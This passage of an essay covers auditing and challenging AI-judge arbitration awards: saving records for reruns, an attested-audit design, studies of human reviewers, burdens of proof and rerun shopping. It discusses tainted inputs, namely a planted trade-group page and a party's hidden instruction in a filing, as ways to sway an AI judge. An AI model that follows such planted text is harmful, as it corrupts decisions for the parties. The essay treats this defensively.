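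The trade group's page may be fair evidence of what builders normally do, in which case the fault was that the homeowner had no chance to answer it. The operator should then compare the original runs with runs that include both the page and her reply, rather than with runs that leave out the page.

### What the operator has to save

A rerun is only as good as the records behind it. For every call to the model, the operator needs to save:

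- the exact text the model received, in order, including the operator's instructions
- the precise version of the model
- the settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when it picks tokens
- each search query, the results it returned, and the text of every page as the model read it
- the output, including summaries that one stage passed to the next.

A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the trade group could edit its page after the award. Cui and Liu's record includes where the software split each document into passages, since splitting it differently can change what the model reads.

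The model is harder to keep once its supplier replaces it. An operator can store an open-weight model indefinitely, but should get the supplier of a commercial model to keep the version available until the deadline for challenges has passed.

### A design for auditing grant decisions

The homeowner also has to trust that the operator's records are genuine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check such records without trusting the organisation that made them. In its setting, a public agency uses an AI model to score research proposals before a human panel decides. The design has five layers and depends on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't read or alter.

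1. The agency computes a digital fingerprint of the original proposal, removes hidden text and metadata, and fingerprints the cleaned version. It records anything suspicious in a report instead of deleting it silently.
2. The chip fingerprints the model, the scoring rules, the prompt and the software, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares these fingerprints with a list that the agency published when it adopted its policy.
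3. Inside the sealed area, the model reads the cleaned proposal and produces scores, reasons and a statement of its uncertainty.
4. Before anything leaves the sealed area, the system signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the time and the evaluation.
5. The agency adds the bundle to a log that shows if anyone has changed or deleted an entry.

An appeal board could then confirm that the agency used the approved model and rules, scored the file the applicant sent, and did not change the scores afterwards. The panel sees the evaluation beside the proposal, makes the decision itself, and records any disagreements with the AI.

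Bicakci would keep the model's weights, detailed scoring rules and intermediate reasoning secret from applicants, who could otherwise write for the model instead of proposing better science. Publishing only fingerprints commits the agency to its rules without revealing them. But if the agency uses a common commercial model, applicants can still practise on the same one. They may also learn the model's preferences from who wins funding.

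The design does not test whether the scores are fair, so a biased model would pass every check as long as it was the approved one. Bicakci also warns that an agency that keeps its own list of approved fingerprints has a conflict of interest. He reports no test of a working system.

Courts could use the signed bundle but could not keep everything secret, because the contractor and homeowner are entitled to know which contract terms and legal rules decide their case. The operator would also have to store each file along with its fingerprint, because a rerun needs the actual text, which nobody can reconstruct from the fingerprint.

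### Whether human reviewers notice

Many systems rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real court files. In a default judgment, the claimant wins because the defendant never responds. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments over debts, and its staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and another 10% should have led to a smaller sum.

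The researchers then had 66 law students review similar cases, half of them with an AI assistant that recommended whether each legal requirement was met. Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. In 18 of the reviewed cases, the request went beyond what the original complaint allowed. Students caught this 94% of the time with the assistant and 61% without it.

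The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. Six cases lacked proper evidence of who owned the debt, and both groups caught only half of them. The assistant quoted passages that the software had matched to the original files, which made its recommendations quick to check. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, so busy court staff might catch fewer mistakes.

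The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Omissions take the most effort to find. A reviewer can look up an invented citation, but as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, she would have to redo the research to find a missed precedent.

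A tainted draft can also pass a careful check. If the AI judge relied on the trade group's page, its draft would quote the 5 mm limit accurately, and a reviewer checking the quotation would find it correct. To detect the taint, she would need to know who wrote the page. We can therefore learn little about planted mistakes from the Los Angeles results, although they are encouraging about honest ones.

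To reduce deference, reviewers can decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists among the methods that work. An arbitrator could write down whether the crack justified withholding payment, then open the draft and explain any difference. This uses up some of the time the AI saved. The operator can also put known errors, including omissions, into practice drafts and count how many each reviewer finds.

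### Who has to prove what

Reruns provide evidence that courts lack about jurors, but the burden of proof can still decide a close case. Suppose the contractor wins 54% of 200 runs with the page and 50% of 200 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 14 points. That is too wide for the homeowner to show that the page helped the contractor, or for the contractor to show that it was harmless, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. With 2,000 runs of each version, the same difference would have an interval of about 1 to 7 points. The operator should pay for the extra runs before letting the burden of proof decide the case.

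The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. With the original figures of 62% and 48%, the homeowner would lose if she had to show that the page probably decided the award, because the chance that it did was only about 23%. Under a presumption of harm like the one in *Remmer*, the contractor would have to show that the page was harmless, and he would lose. The presumption suits AI judges better. Courts moved away from it partly because new trials are expensive, but rerunning an AI judge is cheap.

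The homeowner should still have to show that improper material reached the AI judge, which the saved text can prove. Whoever wants to keep the award should then have to show that the material was harmless. "Harmless" needs a definition before the runs start, for example that the whole confidence interval for the page's effect lies within 3 percentage points of zero. If the page had no effect and each side won about half the time, meeting that standard would take at least 2,100 runs of each version.

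The operator holds the records, so missing records should count in favour of a new decision. Otherwise operators could protect their awards from challenge by keeping no records.

### Shopping for a better result

When reruns are easy to get, a party who lost fairly is also tempted to ask for one. Someone with a 48% chance of winning each run has an 86% chance of winning at least one of three. A party who could request reruns until one was favourable, and keep that result, would almost always win eventually.

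Vague suspicions have a similar effect. Suppose the contractor lost the case and then tested 20 harmless sentences from the homeowner's file, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. There would be about a 64% chance that at least one appeared to have changed the ruling. He could run these tests in private on the same commercial model and report only the sentence that gave a false alarm.

The operator should therefore accept a challenge only if it names specific material and explains why the AI judge should not have seen it. Before the runs start, both sides should know how many there will be, what will change between the versions and what result will justify a new decision. The operator or a neutral expert should do the runs and give both sides all the results. Challenges should also have a deadline, so that the winner can eventually spend the money.

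A contractor who expected to lose could taint his own case by hiding an instruction in his filing, then reveal it only if the award went against him. Under *PATCO v. FLRA*, a court considers whether the party that made the contact benefited from it. That suggests the contractor should not get a second chance because his own instruction failed, but the homeowner should be able to challenge the award if the instruction helped the contractor win.

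### Replacing the award

A successful challenge doesn't mean that the other side wins. Without the page, the contractor won 48% of 200 runs, with an interval of about 41% to 55%. A single new run would settle $40,000 almost by chance, and the majority across the 200 runs is too narrow to mean much. A person should decide such a case. If the trade group's page is fair evidence, she should also see the homeowner's reply to it. If the contractor had won only 5% of the runs without the page, the operator could more reasonably let the AI judge draft a new award.

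The person who reviewed the first award should not review the second. The operator can erase the page from the AI judge's session, but the reviewer has already read a draft that relied on it.
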